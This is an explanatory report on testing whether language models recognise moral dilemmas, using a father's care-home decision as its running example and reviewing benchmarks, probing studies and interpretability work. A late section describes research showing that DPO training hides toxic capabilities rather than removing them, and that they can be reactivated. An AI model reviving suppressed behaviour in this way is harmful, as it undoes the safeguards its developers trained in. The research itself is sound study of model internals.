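Suppose a trained model tells the daughter that both sides have a point. A developer can't tell from that reply alone why the model gave it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) contrasts moral performance, giving acceptable answers, with moral competence, giving them for the right reasons. Haas and colleagues, who drew this distinction, warn that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. To look for competence, the developer can change the question and see whether the answer changes as it should.

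### Six explanations for two kinds of reply

A balanced reply has at least four possible explanations. The model may have detected a conflict between the father's safety and his wish to stay at home. It may rate the two options as equally good, or lack a fact that would decide between them. It may also be avoiding the question with a phrase that fits any dilemma.

A firm verdict for the move has at least two possible explanations. The model may have weighed safety against independence in this case, or it may apply a fixed ranking that always puts safety first.

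Five tests help to separate these explanations:

- **Reversed order.** Show answer B, which respects the father's wish, before answer A, which urges the move.
- **Small improvement.** Replace A with A+, the version with a checklist for visiting care homes. If the model gave a firm verdict, improve the losing option instead, in steps.
- **Added facts.** Supply the doctor's report, which puts the risk of another bad fall slightly higher than the daughter had assumed.
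- **A clear case that resembles the dilemma.** Ask about another father who has fallen twice and wants to stay at home, but who is fit and tripped both times on the same loose rug.
- **A demand to choose.** Make the model pick one option and state what that choice gives up.

| Explanation | Reversed order | Small improvement | Added facts | Loose rug | Demand to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
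| Recognised conflict | Still balanced | Still balanced | Still balanced, but mentions the higher risk | Stay, and fix the rug | Picks one and names a specific loss |
| Indifference | Still balanced | Prefers A+ | Follows whichever side the report favours | Stay, and fix the rug | Picks one and treats the gain as making up for the loss |
| Ignorance | Still undecided | Still undecided | Picks a winner, if this was the missing fact | Stay, and fix the rug | Picks one provisionally and names the missing fact |
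| Evasion | Same stock reply | Same stock reply | Same stock reply | Same stock reply | Refuses, or names a vague loss |
| Real weighing | Same verdict | Changes once the losing option improves enough | May change its verdict or its confidence | Stay, and fix the rug | Names the loss and explains why it counts for less here |
| Fixed ranking, safety first | Same verdict | Same verdict, however much independence the other option adds | Same verdict | Move | Cites safety and treats the loss as irrelevant |

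If the model still gives the balanced reply after seeing the checklist, indifference becomes unlikely. If it also does so after seeing the doctor's report, ignorance becomes less likely, though some other fact could still be missing. The loose rug tests for evasion, because a model with a stock reply will tell the daughter that both sides have a point even though carpet tape would solve the problem. A model that passes all three tests probably recognises the conflict.

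The loose-rug case is the most useful test of firm verdicts. A model that always puts safety first may advise a healthy man to move into care, whereas one that weighs the case should advise him to stay at home.

Reversing the order is one of the checks researchers use most, but it shows only whether an answer is stable. It does not distinguish among the four explanations for a balanced reply or between the two for a firm verdict.

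### Ambiguous scenarios and reversed order

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) introduced MoralChoice, the benchmark that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used on their trained model. It contains 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, such as whether to tell a white lie, and 687 low-ambiguity ones, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian. Many later studies borrow this distinction between hard and easy cases. The researchers tested 28 models and estimated how likely each was to choose each action, how uncertain it was, and whether its choice held when the form of the question changed.

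In the clear scenarios, most models chose the action that common sense favours. In the ambiguous ones, most were highly uncertain, although some had a clear preference and some changed their answers when the form of the question changed. A few of the smallest models, including OpenAI's text-ada-001, were also unusually uncertain about the clear scenarios, so uncertainty alone was not a reliable sign that a scenario was difficult.

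*Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) reproduces an ambiguous scenario in which a driver has hit a deer and must either leave it badly injured on the road or kill it to end its pain. Both actions are unpleasant, but the paper notes that even in ambiguous scenarios one action fits common sense better, so "ambiguous" does not mean that the options are incomparable. A model that firmly chooses to end the deer's pain has therefore not necessarily missed a conflict. If a model wavers, the cause could be a value conflict, indifference between the options or missing information.

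Stable answers are no easier to interpret than unstable ones. In the DeepMind experiment, training more than halved the number of times the model changed its answer when a dilemma was presented differently, but it did not improve the model's moral judgement.

Removing order effects doesn't remove all inconsistency. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models compare every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks. The models chose the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should sacrifice, the larger US city, or the isotope with the longer half-life. They saw each pair in both orders and in four wordings.

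The researchers then checked whether a single ranking plus random noise could explain the choices. If a model with such a ranking picks X over Y 60% of the time and Y over Z 70% of the time, it should pick X over Z at least 70% of the time. GPT-OSS 20B broke this rule on the car dilemmas. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete. Violations remained significant for every model and task even when the researchers compared only choices made with the same wording and order.

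Chawla and colleagues propose that each of a model's answers comes from one of several internally consistent rankings. On the car dilemmas, they estimate that the effective number of rankings is one for Gemma 4 31B, 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B and 2.6 for human judgements. Their proposal resembles Hájek and Rabinowicz's picture of a person with several permissible orderings. It also fits the observation in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives.

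But the same analysis finds 4.9 rankings behind OLMo 3 7B's comparisons of city populations, even though cities have only one correct ranking by population. Multiple rankings therefore need not reflect multiple values. A model might sometimes judge a city by its fame and sometimes by the size of its state. The highest estimates are also the least certain, because the method recovered up to four rankings well in simulated data but did worse with five.

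### Varying the facts

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment similar to the added-facts test. Someone witnesses a crime and must decide whether to report it. The researchers varied how close the wrongdoer was to the witness, from a stranger to a family member. They also varied the seriousness of the crime in four steps. For an assault, these ranged from a shove in a hallway to a beating that puts the victim in hospital. Six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini, answered 1,296 prompts with yes or no and a reason. A third of the prompts asked whether reporting is right, a third whether people do report, and a third whether the model itself would.

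All six models favoured reporting more often as the crime became more serious and less often as the relationship to the wrongdoer became closer, which suggests that they were not giving a stock answer. But these two factors had much less effect on the models' own decisions than on their predictions about people. On average, the models called reporting right, and said that they would report, more than 90% of the time. They predicted that people would report only about half the time.

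o3-mini's answers about one dilemma, in which someone sees their best friend break into a house, illustrate the difference. The model said that reporting the friend is right, and its reason contained no words that the researchers' dictionary links to loyalty. But it answered no when asked whether people do report the friend, and two-thirds of the moral words in that reason concerned loyalty.

This could be a sign of suppressed conflict, since the model can describe the pull of loyalty but leaves it out of its verdict. A simpler explanation is that loyalty may explain what people do without giving them a good reason to do it, just as someone can predict that most drivers will speed without thinking they should. The researchers also acknowledge that their dilemma has a fairly clear expected answer, to report the crime. Asking the model whether loyalty counts at all against reporting could help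 distinguish between these explanations.

The care question would make a better test because neither answer is the obvious default. A developer could vary the number of falls and the strength of the father's wish. When the wish is stronger, a model that weighs the two should recommend the move only after more falls. The strength of the wish should not affect the recommendation of a model that applies a fixed ranking.

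The experiment doesn't test for ignorance, because it gave the models no way to ask for more information. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) assess five abilities, including whether a model can recognise that it needs to know more. They criticise earlier tests for rarely checking this and for relying on prepackaged scenarios with the morally relevant features already highlighted. A model that asks whether the father hit his head would do well on this measure. To find out whether ignorance was the only difficulty, the developer would still have to answer the model's question and see whether it then reached a verdict.

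### Signs of a fixed ranking

If each model had a fixed ranking of values, models from different developers might disagree in predictable ways. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such disagreements in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values that Claude models express in real conversations, and had language models write questions in which the two values in a pair conflict. In one question, a user about to address a board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs.

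Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the questions, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 by how strongly it favoured each value. In a varied set of 300,000 questions, at least two models disagreed significantly on over 220,000, and most of the models diverged substantially on over 70,000. The differences depended partly on the developer. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Gemini models emphasised emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency.

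These patterns are consistent with fixed rankings, but also with models that weigh each case using different weights. The team wrote variants of each question in which the user leans towards one value, but these change only the user's opinion, not the facts, so they can't show which explanation is right.

Some of the disagreement may come from the developers' own instructions. The researchers had three models judge whether five OpenAI models had followed OpenAI's detailed public specification of how its models should behave. One of the judges, o3, was also among the five. All five models failed to comply on 1.1% of randomly chosen questions, and on 5.1% of questions where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly with one another. The researchers traced such cases to principles that contradict each other or can be read in several ways. The judges' agreement score was only 0.42, where 0 is chance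 and 1 is perfect agreement. A developer who trains a model on such a document unintentionally leaves some conflicts unresolved, and the model may settle them in a way that nobody chose.

In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's ranking of values stays the same from one setting to another. They studied ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each model first rated 40 short descriptions of people who hold particular values. It then answered 1,440 questions built on 12 pairs of opposed values, such as power and concern for everyone's welfare. GPT-4o wrote the questions and scored the answers, and its scores agreed with those of human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another.

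Benevolence and tradition ranked higher in concrete conflicts than on the questionnaire for all ten models. Self-direction moved up in eight, conformity moved down in nine, and security moved in no consistent direction. The care question sets security against self-direction, so a developer who relied on the questionnaire would probably underestimate how much weight most of these models give to the father's wish.

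The team also told the models which side to take. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the model supported the value most when told to argue for it, less when given no side, and least when told to argue against it. This result rules out a ranking of values so rigid that it overrides instructions, but it does not show how a model weighs values when nobody has assigned it a side.

The models also gave less priority to pleasure and more to security and reaching goals when the researchers raised the stakes, set a time limit and demanded a binding choice. On the care question, being forced to choose might therefore push a model towards the move. The test changed all three conditions at once, so it can't show how much of the shift came from the forced choice. Developers who force a choice should leave out the deadline.

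### Recognising ambivalence

A more direct approach is to let a model answer that a choice is unresolved and check when it does so. *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) collected 345 long, high-stakes dilemmas written by people and added 11 descriptions of a "Character A" to each. For the care question, one description might present a daughter who gives equal weight to her father's safety and his wish, and another might present a daughter who cares about both but puts safety first. The model is asked whether the character would find the move acceptable and can answer yes, no or ambiguous.

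"Ambiguous" is the right answer only for the daughter who is torn. The right answer for the daughter who leans towards safety is "yes", because her case resembles a dilemma but is clear. Lee and colleagues also asked whether she would feel discomfort about her choice, and the right answer is again "yes". The table shows how often five of their 14 models answered correctly.

| Model | Torn character | Leaning character | Discomfort of leaning character |
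|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 93% | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 24% | 95% | 99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 51% | 95% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 12% | 97% | 95% |
| Mistral-123B | 63% | 85% | 86% |
| Random guessing | 33% | 33% | 50% |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-3.1 did worse than guessing on torn characters because they usually gave a definite answer. Mistral-123B recognised torn characters most often but made more mistakes about leaning ones. Averaged across the two columns, Mistral-123B scored 74%, Claude 4 Sonnet 73%, GPT-5 60% and DeepSeek-3.1 55%. A developer who tested only clear cases would rank DeepSeek-3.1 first. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

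The discomfort column suggests that the definite answers don't come from a failure to detect the losing side. GPT-5 almost always answered correctly that a character who leans one way would still be uneasy. It wasn't attributing discomfort to everyone, because 96% of the time it also answered correctly that a single-minded character would feel none.

In some cases the model's written reasoning described a conflict that its answer left out. One dilemma involved debiting a customer's account without consent to save an employee's job. Qwen3-32B wrote that the character would have to balance the two, wrote "maybe" on each side, and then answered no. This looks like suppression of the conflict, although written reasoning is also an output and may not reflect the model's internal states.

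GPT-5 recognised a character's final ambivalence 60% of the time when she started out favouring one side and came to endorse both equally, and 24% of the time when she was torn from the start. Perhaps the change of mind draws attention to the other side.

CLASH mostly tests reading comprehension, since the description states what the character values. Two people with no knowledge of the research scored 93% overall on a sample, so the task is fair, but a model could pass it and still never treat a choice as hard when giving its own advice. The torn characters endorse both sides equally, which is consistent with indifference as well as incomparability, and the benchmark doesn't include improved versions of the options to distinguish the two.

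*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares models' advice with people's judgements of real dilemmas. The models matched people when most people agreed. When people were divided, the models tended to approximate the majority view and drew on a narrower set of values than people did. Prompting the models to consider more values substantially reduced the gap, so they could apparently draw on more values than they normally did.

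### Choosing and saying what is lost

A model that has weighed a dilemma should be able to explain what counts against its own recommendation. *MOREBENCH* (2025) introduces a benchmark for such explanations, with 1,000 dilemmas and 23,018 criteria for judging how well a model reasons about them. The criteria were written by 53 experts in moral philosophy. Each is weighted from −3, for something that would badly damage an answer, to +3, for something essential.

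For the care question, a criterion for identifying considerations might be that the model mentions the father's right to decide where he lives. A criterion for logic might be that it explains why the risk of another fall does or doesn't outweigh that right. A stock reply could meet the first criterion but would probably fail the second.

The benchmark is designed to leave the verdict open. In a check on 30 dilemmas, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that chance could easily explain.

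GPT-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, graded the written reasoning of 14 models, including itself. On average, the models satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harm, 53% of those about identifying considerations, and 48% of those about integrating considerations logically. The 48% comes from the paper's table of results, but its text gives 41.5%. The lower score for logic is consistent with models finding it easier to list both sides than to relate them, though the five-point difference is small.

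Two Claude models scored only 32% and 39% on helpfulness. The researchers found that these models often gave a detached analysis and recommended a "nuanced compromise" without concrete steps. On the care question, such a response might advise the daughter to balance safety with independence, which she already knew she had to do.

Longer reasoning has more chances to meet a scoring criterion, and in several model families the smallest model, which tends to write out more of its reasoning, scored highest. The quality of a model's reasoning was only loosely related to the quality of its final answer, with a correlation of 0.47 after correcting for length and 0.21 without the correction. A model can therefore reason well and still give the daughter an answer that leaves out what her father would lose. Because the benchmark doesn't pair each dilemma with a version in which the facts differ, a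 model could also score well by applying the same thorough template to every dilemma.

Requiring a choice between two options may also be too restrictive, because a good adviser might suggest a third. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added two options to each of 307 dilemmas. One was a compromise that kept something important from each side, such as having a carer visit the father every morning. The other reframed the question, for instance by asking what the father himself would accept after another fall. Five people and 15 models then chose from the four options for each dilemma.

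People picked one of the added options about 60% of the time, whether a person or GPT-5 had written it. The models picked one 41% of the time when people had written the options and 82% of the time when GPT-5 had. The difference was about as large for models from other developers as for GPT-5.

| Who chose | Options written by people | Options written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 62.2% |
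| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 90.2% |
| All 15 models | 41.0% | 82.0% |

The two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, so Choi and colleagues don't claim that authorship caused the difference. But people's choices barely differed between the two sets, which makes it less likely that one set of dilemmas suited compromise better. The models may have been responding to the style of the options, in which case their preference for compromise is weak evidence that they recognise a conflict.

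Both people and models rarely chose an added option in advice dilemmas about safety and security. The care question may belong to this group, so a model that rejects compromise there isn't necessarily ignoring the father's wish. The loose rug would again be a useful check, because a model that recommends a daily carer for a man who only needs a safer floor prefers compromise regardless of the facts.

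### Entropy and the small improvement test

Another way to look for hard choices is to measure how evenly a model divides its answers. The usual measure is entropy. If a model chooses A with probability p and B otherwise, then:

entropy = −p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

An even split has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 90/10 split has 0.47 bits. Entropy is easy to calculate, but a high value may not mean that the choice was hard for the model.

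But Wang objects that uncertainty and equality also raise entropy, and this objection holds for any single comparison. An even split on the care question would look the same whether it came from a value conflict, indifference, the lack of the doctor's report or random choice. Wang extends the objection to perplexity, a related measure of how poorly a language model predicts the next piece of text.

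Low entropy is also poor evidence that a choice is easy. In the earlier example, reinforcement learning turned a 60/40 split into a 98% chance of answer A. This reduced the entropy from 0.97 bits to 0.14, although the facts about the father stayed the same.

The small improvement test can detect some of what entropy misses because it uses more than one comparison. The table gives predictions for four models that all split evenly between A and B, assuming that the checklist in A+ is worth half a point on the Bradley-Terry scale. In the torn model, which follows Chawla and colleagues' account, half the answers come from a ranking that puts A three points ahead and half from one that puts B three points ahead. The model with a missing fact has the same two rankings, but each is correct under a different doctor's report.

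| Cause of the even split | A+ chosen over A | A+ chosen over B | A chosen over B after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 62% | 62% | 50% |
| Conflicting rankings | 62% | 52% | 50% |
| Missing fact | 62% | 52% | 95% or 5% |
| Random choice | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last column assumes that the report affects only the model that lacked it. The entropy before any changes is 1 bit in all four rows. Comparing A+ with B distinguishes equality from conflict, but not conflict from missing facts. Adding the report distinguishes those two, and comparing A+ with A identifies random choice. The small improvement test therefore answers the half of Wang's objection that concerns equality, and the added-facts test is needed to answer the rest.

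A model might still be unsure which weighting of safety and independence is correct, which a doctor's report can't resolve. Its choices would match those of a torn model in every column. Behavioural tests therefore can't settle the dispute between incomparability and ignorance about values, for models or for people.

The test is more practical for models than for human annotators, because it would need either a great many annotators or many answers from each. With 400 answers per comparison, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so the predictions of 62% and 52% are about four standard errors apart. Lambert puts the price of a model's label at under a cent, and at that price 400 answers would cost less than $4. The developer should improve B as well as A, for the reason given with the tie models. She should also start with a pair on which the model's answers are divided, because a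 small effect would not show if the model already picked A 98% of the time.

Wang would probably not accept passing the test as proof that the model finds the choice hard. In his view, a language model that correctly labels hard choices is predicting how people tend to respond rather than deliberating about the options. The difference matters if the model is to make the decision itself. An accurate prediction may be enough for a developer who wants the model to warn the daughter that her question has no clear answer.

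A brief search found no study that applies the small improvement test to a language model's handling of dilemmas, though one may exist. It found partial versions of the other four tests, but no study that runs all five on the same dilemmas, as the table of explanations requires.

The closest work is *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, which found that models kept choosing the bundle with the best single item, even when that bundle had only one item and the other had 20. A choice that stays the same after so much is added to the other side indicates a fixed ranking. When models were given only some of a person's comparisons, an explicit "not enough information" option helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognise questions that had no answer, but led Claude 4.5 Sonnet to choose the option even when the answer followed from the preferences it had been given. A developer who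 runs the small improvement test should therefore collect choices between A+ and B both with and without an "incomparable" option, and include some pairs that have a clear winner.

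## Tests inside the model for a represented or suppressed conflict

If a model always urges the daughter to move her father into care, its internal activations may or may not represent his wish to stay at home, and its replies can't show which. Two studies from 2026 used probes to look for moral conflict inside language models. Both found suggestive patterns, but neither had the controls needed to show that the patterns represented conflict.

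### How a linear probe works

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. To train a probe, a researcher runs labelled texts through the model without changing it and saves the list from one layer, often at the last token. Call that list h. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, b, and turns the total into a probability:

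P(label is 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Training adjusts the probe's weights, w, until its probabilities fit the labels. These weights define a direction in activation space, and the probability rises as a text's activations lie further along it. The researcher then checks the probe on new texts.

If a probe correctly identifies 95% of new texts that mention a threat to someone's independence, the activations contain information that separates those texts from the rest. This is a weak result, because the text already contained that information. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that in a deterministic model the complete input constrains the activations that follow, so a probe shows how the model has organised the information it was given. When the daughter writes that her father "wants to stay at home", a probe may be detecting only those words. A developer should at least check whether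 a classifier given only the words performs as well.

A model may also contain information that it doesn't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that models can encode linguistic properties that their task does not require. Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe has found by removing it and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that such tests have shown that a probe's accuracy need not match the information's importance to the task. It also cites highly accurate probes that exploited the task's format.

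In an experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model had to pick the correct value from about 50 candidates. When it picked a wrong one, a probe on the final layer still recovered the correct value 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance. A suppressed conflict might look similar, with the father's wish readable in the final layer but missing from the reply. But the experiment's task had one correct answer, so leaving it out was clearly a mistake. A model that leaves out the father's wish may have weighed it and found that it mattered less than his safety.

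What a probe detects also depends on the label it is trained to predict. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) trained probes to predict how a model would settle conflicting instructions, using its activations just before it began to answer. The probes scored above 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. But they detected the model's decision, which can be readable even if the model did not represent both sides of the conflict. The probe direction for conflicts between a developer's instructions and a user's also differed from the directions for conflicts between social roles, so a probe trained on one kind of conflict may miss another.

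### A conflict score from two probes

*Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, 2026) measures conflict as disagreement between two probes. (This Xu is not the one who defends disagreement as an end in itself.) The study covers six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters and takes its labels from ETHICS, a benchmark with separate sets of scenarios for five approaches to ethics. The conflict test uses only deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties, and utilitarianism, which judges them by their consequences.

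The probes read a layer 90% of the way through the model. If p_d and p_u are the probabilities from the deontology and utilitarian probes, each probe's confidence is its distance from an even guess, c = 2|p − 0.5|, and the conflict score is:

C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u)

The score is the difference between two predictions multiplied by the lower of their confidences. Using the lower confidence is meant to exclude scenarios on which a probe is merely unsure. Predictions of 0.95 and 0.10 differ by 0.85 and have confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, so the score is 0.85 × 0.8, or 0.68. Predictions of 0.60 and 0.40 differ by 0.2 and both have a confidence of 0.2, so the score is 0.04.

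Xu and colleagues then took the scenarios with conflict scores in the top and bottom quarters and had three models answer each one ten times, using a setting that makes answers vary more. All three models gave more varied answers, as measured by entropy, to the scenarios with higher scores.

| Model | Scenarios | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 62 | 0.36 | 0.12 to 0.56 |
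| Qwen-2.5-7B | 200 | 0.29 | 0.16 to 0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62 | 0.32 | 0.07 to 0.53 |

At correlations of this size, the score accounts for 8% to 13% of the variation in entropy. The share is probably lower for scenarios in general, because leaving out the middle half of the scores tends to strengthen a correlation.

The number of scenarios is also puzzling. The researchers sampled 200 for each model and report that fewer than 5% of answers were unreadable. That is fewer than 100 of 2,000 answers, so more than 100 scenarios should have had no unreadable answers. But only 62 remained for Mistral and Llama after the researchers filtered for readable choices.

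They suggest that heavy alignment training may mask conflict without resolving it, because the correlation is weaker in Llama-3.3-70B than in Mistral-7B. But it is weaker still in the small Qwen model, and the three intervals overlap almost entirely. All three models had already been through instruction training. The conflict test included no versions from before that training, so it can't show what alignment training changed.

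Nearly half of Llama's scenarios had a conflict score of zero, which Xu and colleagues also connect with heavy alignment. If they are right, this suggests that the conflict was not suppressed, because a suppressed conflict would remain in the activations and the probes found none there. The set of low-scoring scenarios also changed considerably when the researchers retrained the probes on resampled data, with an overlap of only 0.29, where 1 is a perfect match.

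### Why the score may not measure conflict

A more basic problem is that the two probes predict different things. Each utilitarian item contains a pleasant scenario and an unpleasant one in random order, and its label records whether the pleasant one comes first. The label for each deontology item records whether something should occur, given an excuse. A gap between p_d and p_u is therefore not a disagreement about the same act.

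If swapping the two scenarios in a utilitarian item lowers p_u from 0.95 to 0.05 while p_d stays at 0.10, the conflict score drops from 0.68 to 0.04, although nothing of moral importance has changed.

Because the two sets of items have different formats, at least one probe must also work on text unlike its training data. Xu and colleagues found that their probes stayed highly confident when they failed on another framework's items, so the confidence term in the score can't reliably filter out bad predictions.

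In the first check they ran after submitting the paper, the researchers reworded the scenarios without changing their meaning. The probes' predictions for the two versions had a low correlation, so the probes were responding partly to the benchmark's wording. A probe for the father's independence should give about the same result whether the daughter writes that he "wants to stay at home" or that he "won't hear of leaving the house".

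They also tried steering, adding a probe's direction to the model's activations as it ran. This changed how often the model picked option A over option B but did not make its ethical judgements more accurate. This result would be expected if the utilitarian probe had learned position, since its label records position.

Finally, they acknowledge that they did not control for difficulty. A long or ambiguous scenario could make the probes disagree and the answers vary, without either causing the other. To rule this out, they would have to compare scenarios of similar difficulty, measured, for example, by how narrowly the model prefers one answer.

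Xu and colleagues maintain that several descriptive findings hold despite these problems, including how each framework becomes readable from layer to layer, how the frameworks overlap, and how unevenly probes trained on one framework transfer to others. The deontology probe was right on 67% of virtue items, but the commonsense probe was right on only 51% of justice items, which is about chance. Xu and colleagues see this uneven transfer as evidence that models do more than sort acts into good and bad. But if the probes respond to wording, uneven transfer may partly reflect which sets of items are worded alike.

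### Do models represent "moral tension itself"?

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses texts written as dilemmas to study three base models (models not yet given instruction or preference training) with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Its categories come from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into six foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty.

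For each foundation, he trained a probe to separate 40 moral sentences from neutral sentences of similar length, structure and topic. He then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 300 dilemmas, 20 for each of the 15 pairs of foundations. In one dilemma between care and authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. The care question would probably count as care against liberty.

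A separate probe for each pair of foundations learned to distinguish its dilemmas from matched neutral text. At their best layers, these probes averaged 94.2% accuracy. Each probe had only about four held-out test examples, so Reblitz-Richardson treats the figure as a sign that the dilemmas are easy to detect, not as a precise estimate.

He next compared the directions in activation space for care, liberty and care-against-liberty dilemmas. The care and liberty directions define a plane, and the subspace score measures how much of the dilemma direction lies in that plane, from 0 for none to 1 for all. If the care and liberty directions were at right angles and the dilemma direction had a cosine similarity of 0.24 with each, the score would be 0.24² + 0.24², or about 0.12.

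In the smallest model, the average score was 0.118 for foundations a dilemma involved and 0.044 for those it did not, a ratio of 2.7. These figures use the best layer for each pair, which inflates them. Averaged over all layers, the scores were 0.091 and 0.039, a ratio of 2.3. The pattern also appeared in the other two models, so the dilemma probes seem to reflect which foundations a dilemma involves.

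Reblitz-Richardson goes further and concludes that the model "represents moral tension itself, not a pre-resolved judgment". One reason is that the two foundations contributed almost equally to the part of the dilemma direction that lay in their plane. Another is that about 88% of the direction lay outside that plane, which he attributes to features specific to conflict.

Neither reason is strong. A text that mentions care and liberty equally could produce a balanced direction without any conflict between them. As for the 88%, he says elsewhere that the part outside the moral directions probably comes from a difference in style, because the dilemmas are short narratives and the single-foundation sentences are plain statements. In support of that explanation, the dilemmas no longer grouped apart from the single foundations when he kept only the part of each direction within the moral subspace.

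The study has no texts that mention both values without setting them against each other, and this control is needed to determine whether a probe detects the conflict itself. The study's neutral texts have no moral content, so a probe can distinguish dilemmas from them by detecting moral language, strong emotion or the two topics. Comparing the correct foundations with the wrong ones rules out general moral language as the explanation, but the probe could still be detecting that both topics are present.

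Suitable controls for the care question could look like this:

| Text | Safety | Independence | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| He has fallen twice and wants to stay at home. | Favours moving | Favours staying | Yes |
| He has fallen twice and wants to move into a care home near his friends. | Favours moving | Favours moving | No |
| His family moved him against his will into a home where he keeps falling. | Lost | Lost | No |

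The middle text has the same topics as the dilemma, and the last one is at least as unhappy in tone. A probe that separated the dilemma from both, across many topics and wordings, would be detecting something much closer to conflict. The developer would also need to test the version with twenty falls and the gas left on, where the values still conflict but the choice is easy, because the probe might otherwise be detecting difficulty.

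The behavioural study by Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, compared models' values in concrete conflicts with an abstract, conflict-free baseline. Tests inside the model would need more than this baseline, because an abstract question differs from a concrete dilemma in more than the conflict. Zhang and colleagues used templates to fix each scenario's structure and had a language model supply only the story. A developer could use one such template for both a dilemma and its controls, changing only whether the values oppose each other.

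Reblitz-Richardson also ran causal checks on the 7-billion-parameter model. Removing a foundation's direction affected text about that foundation more than text about the others, and adding more of the direction had a stronger effect. He notes that he did not compare these effects with those of random directions. The checks also covered only single foundations, so they don't show that the dilemma directions influence what a model writes.

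### Evidence that would show suppression

Base models have had no preference training, so a study of base models alone can't show that such training suppressed anything. Showing suppression would take four results from the same model on the same dilemmas.

| Result | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Probes can read the conflict before and after training | The model never represented the conflict, or training erased it |
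| The reading survives rewording and matched controls | The probe detects wording, topic or tone |
| The conflict affected the answers before training but no longer does | The answers never depended on it, or still do |
| Altering the internal signal brings the conflict back into the answers | The information is present but plays no part in the answers |

A base model's answers are hard to compare with the trained model's, because a base model continues text and may not reply to the daughter at all. A developer can put a few sample questions and answers in the prompt, but a better starting point is an intermediate model trained on example answers and not yet on preference comparisons. Any later change is then due to the preference training.

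A model can take the father's wish into account without mentioning it, so a failure to mention it isn't enough to establish the third result. The developer has to vary the strength of his wish, as in the behavioural tests. If the intermediate model's advice changes and the trained model's advice doesn't, the conflict has stopped affecting the answers.

The last result is the easiest to produce artificially. Steering usually adds a fixed amount of a direction to the activations, and adding enough of an "independence" direction might make almost any model write about independence, including one that no longer represents the father's wish. Amplifying the signal already present is safer because it has no effect when that signal is zero. For example, if the daughter's question registers 0.2 above the average for neutral text along the conflict direction, tripling the difference raises it to 0.6.

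The developer should compare the effect of amplification with the effects of a random direction of the same size and a direction for hesitant language, because a model that only sounds less sure hasn't recovered the conflict. The advice should again depend on how strongly the father wants to stay. When the only problem is a loose rug, the model should still recommend fixing the rug after amplification.

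### Before and after preference training

The closest example of this kind of evidence concerns toxic language. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined GPT2-medium, a small, older model, before and after DPO. They first trained a probe to recognise toxic comments, then used its direction to find vectors in the network that make toxic words more likely. Subtracting one of these vectors from the model's activations made its text less toxic.

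Lee and colleagues then ran DPO with 24,576 pairs in which the non-toxic text was always preferred. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic replies, the model's toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic vectors hardly changed, but small adjustments throughout the network had shifted its activations so that the prompts triggered these vectors less. When the researchers reactivated the vectors, the model produced toxic text again.

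This shows that DPO can hide an ability without removing it. But the ability to write toxic text is different from a representation of a particular prompt. A model might keep the ability to weigh independence against safety but not activate it when the daughter asks her question. A probe on her prompt would then find no conflict, although the right intervention could restore one. By this report's definition, the conflict would be absent from the model's representation of that prompt rather than suppressed, but it would be much easier to recover than one the model had never learned to represent.

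Later work suggests that recovery might not be simple. According to *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), DPO's reduction in toxicity is spread over roughly half of the model's neurons. If preference training hides conflicts in the same way, there may be no single change to reverse, and failing to restore a conflict along one direction would be weak evidence that it was gone.

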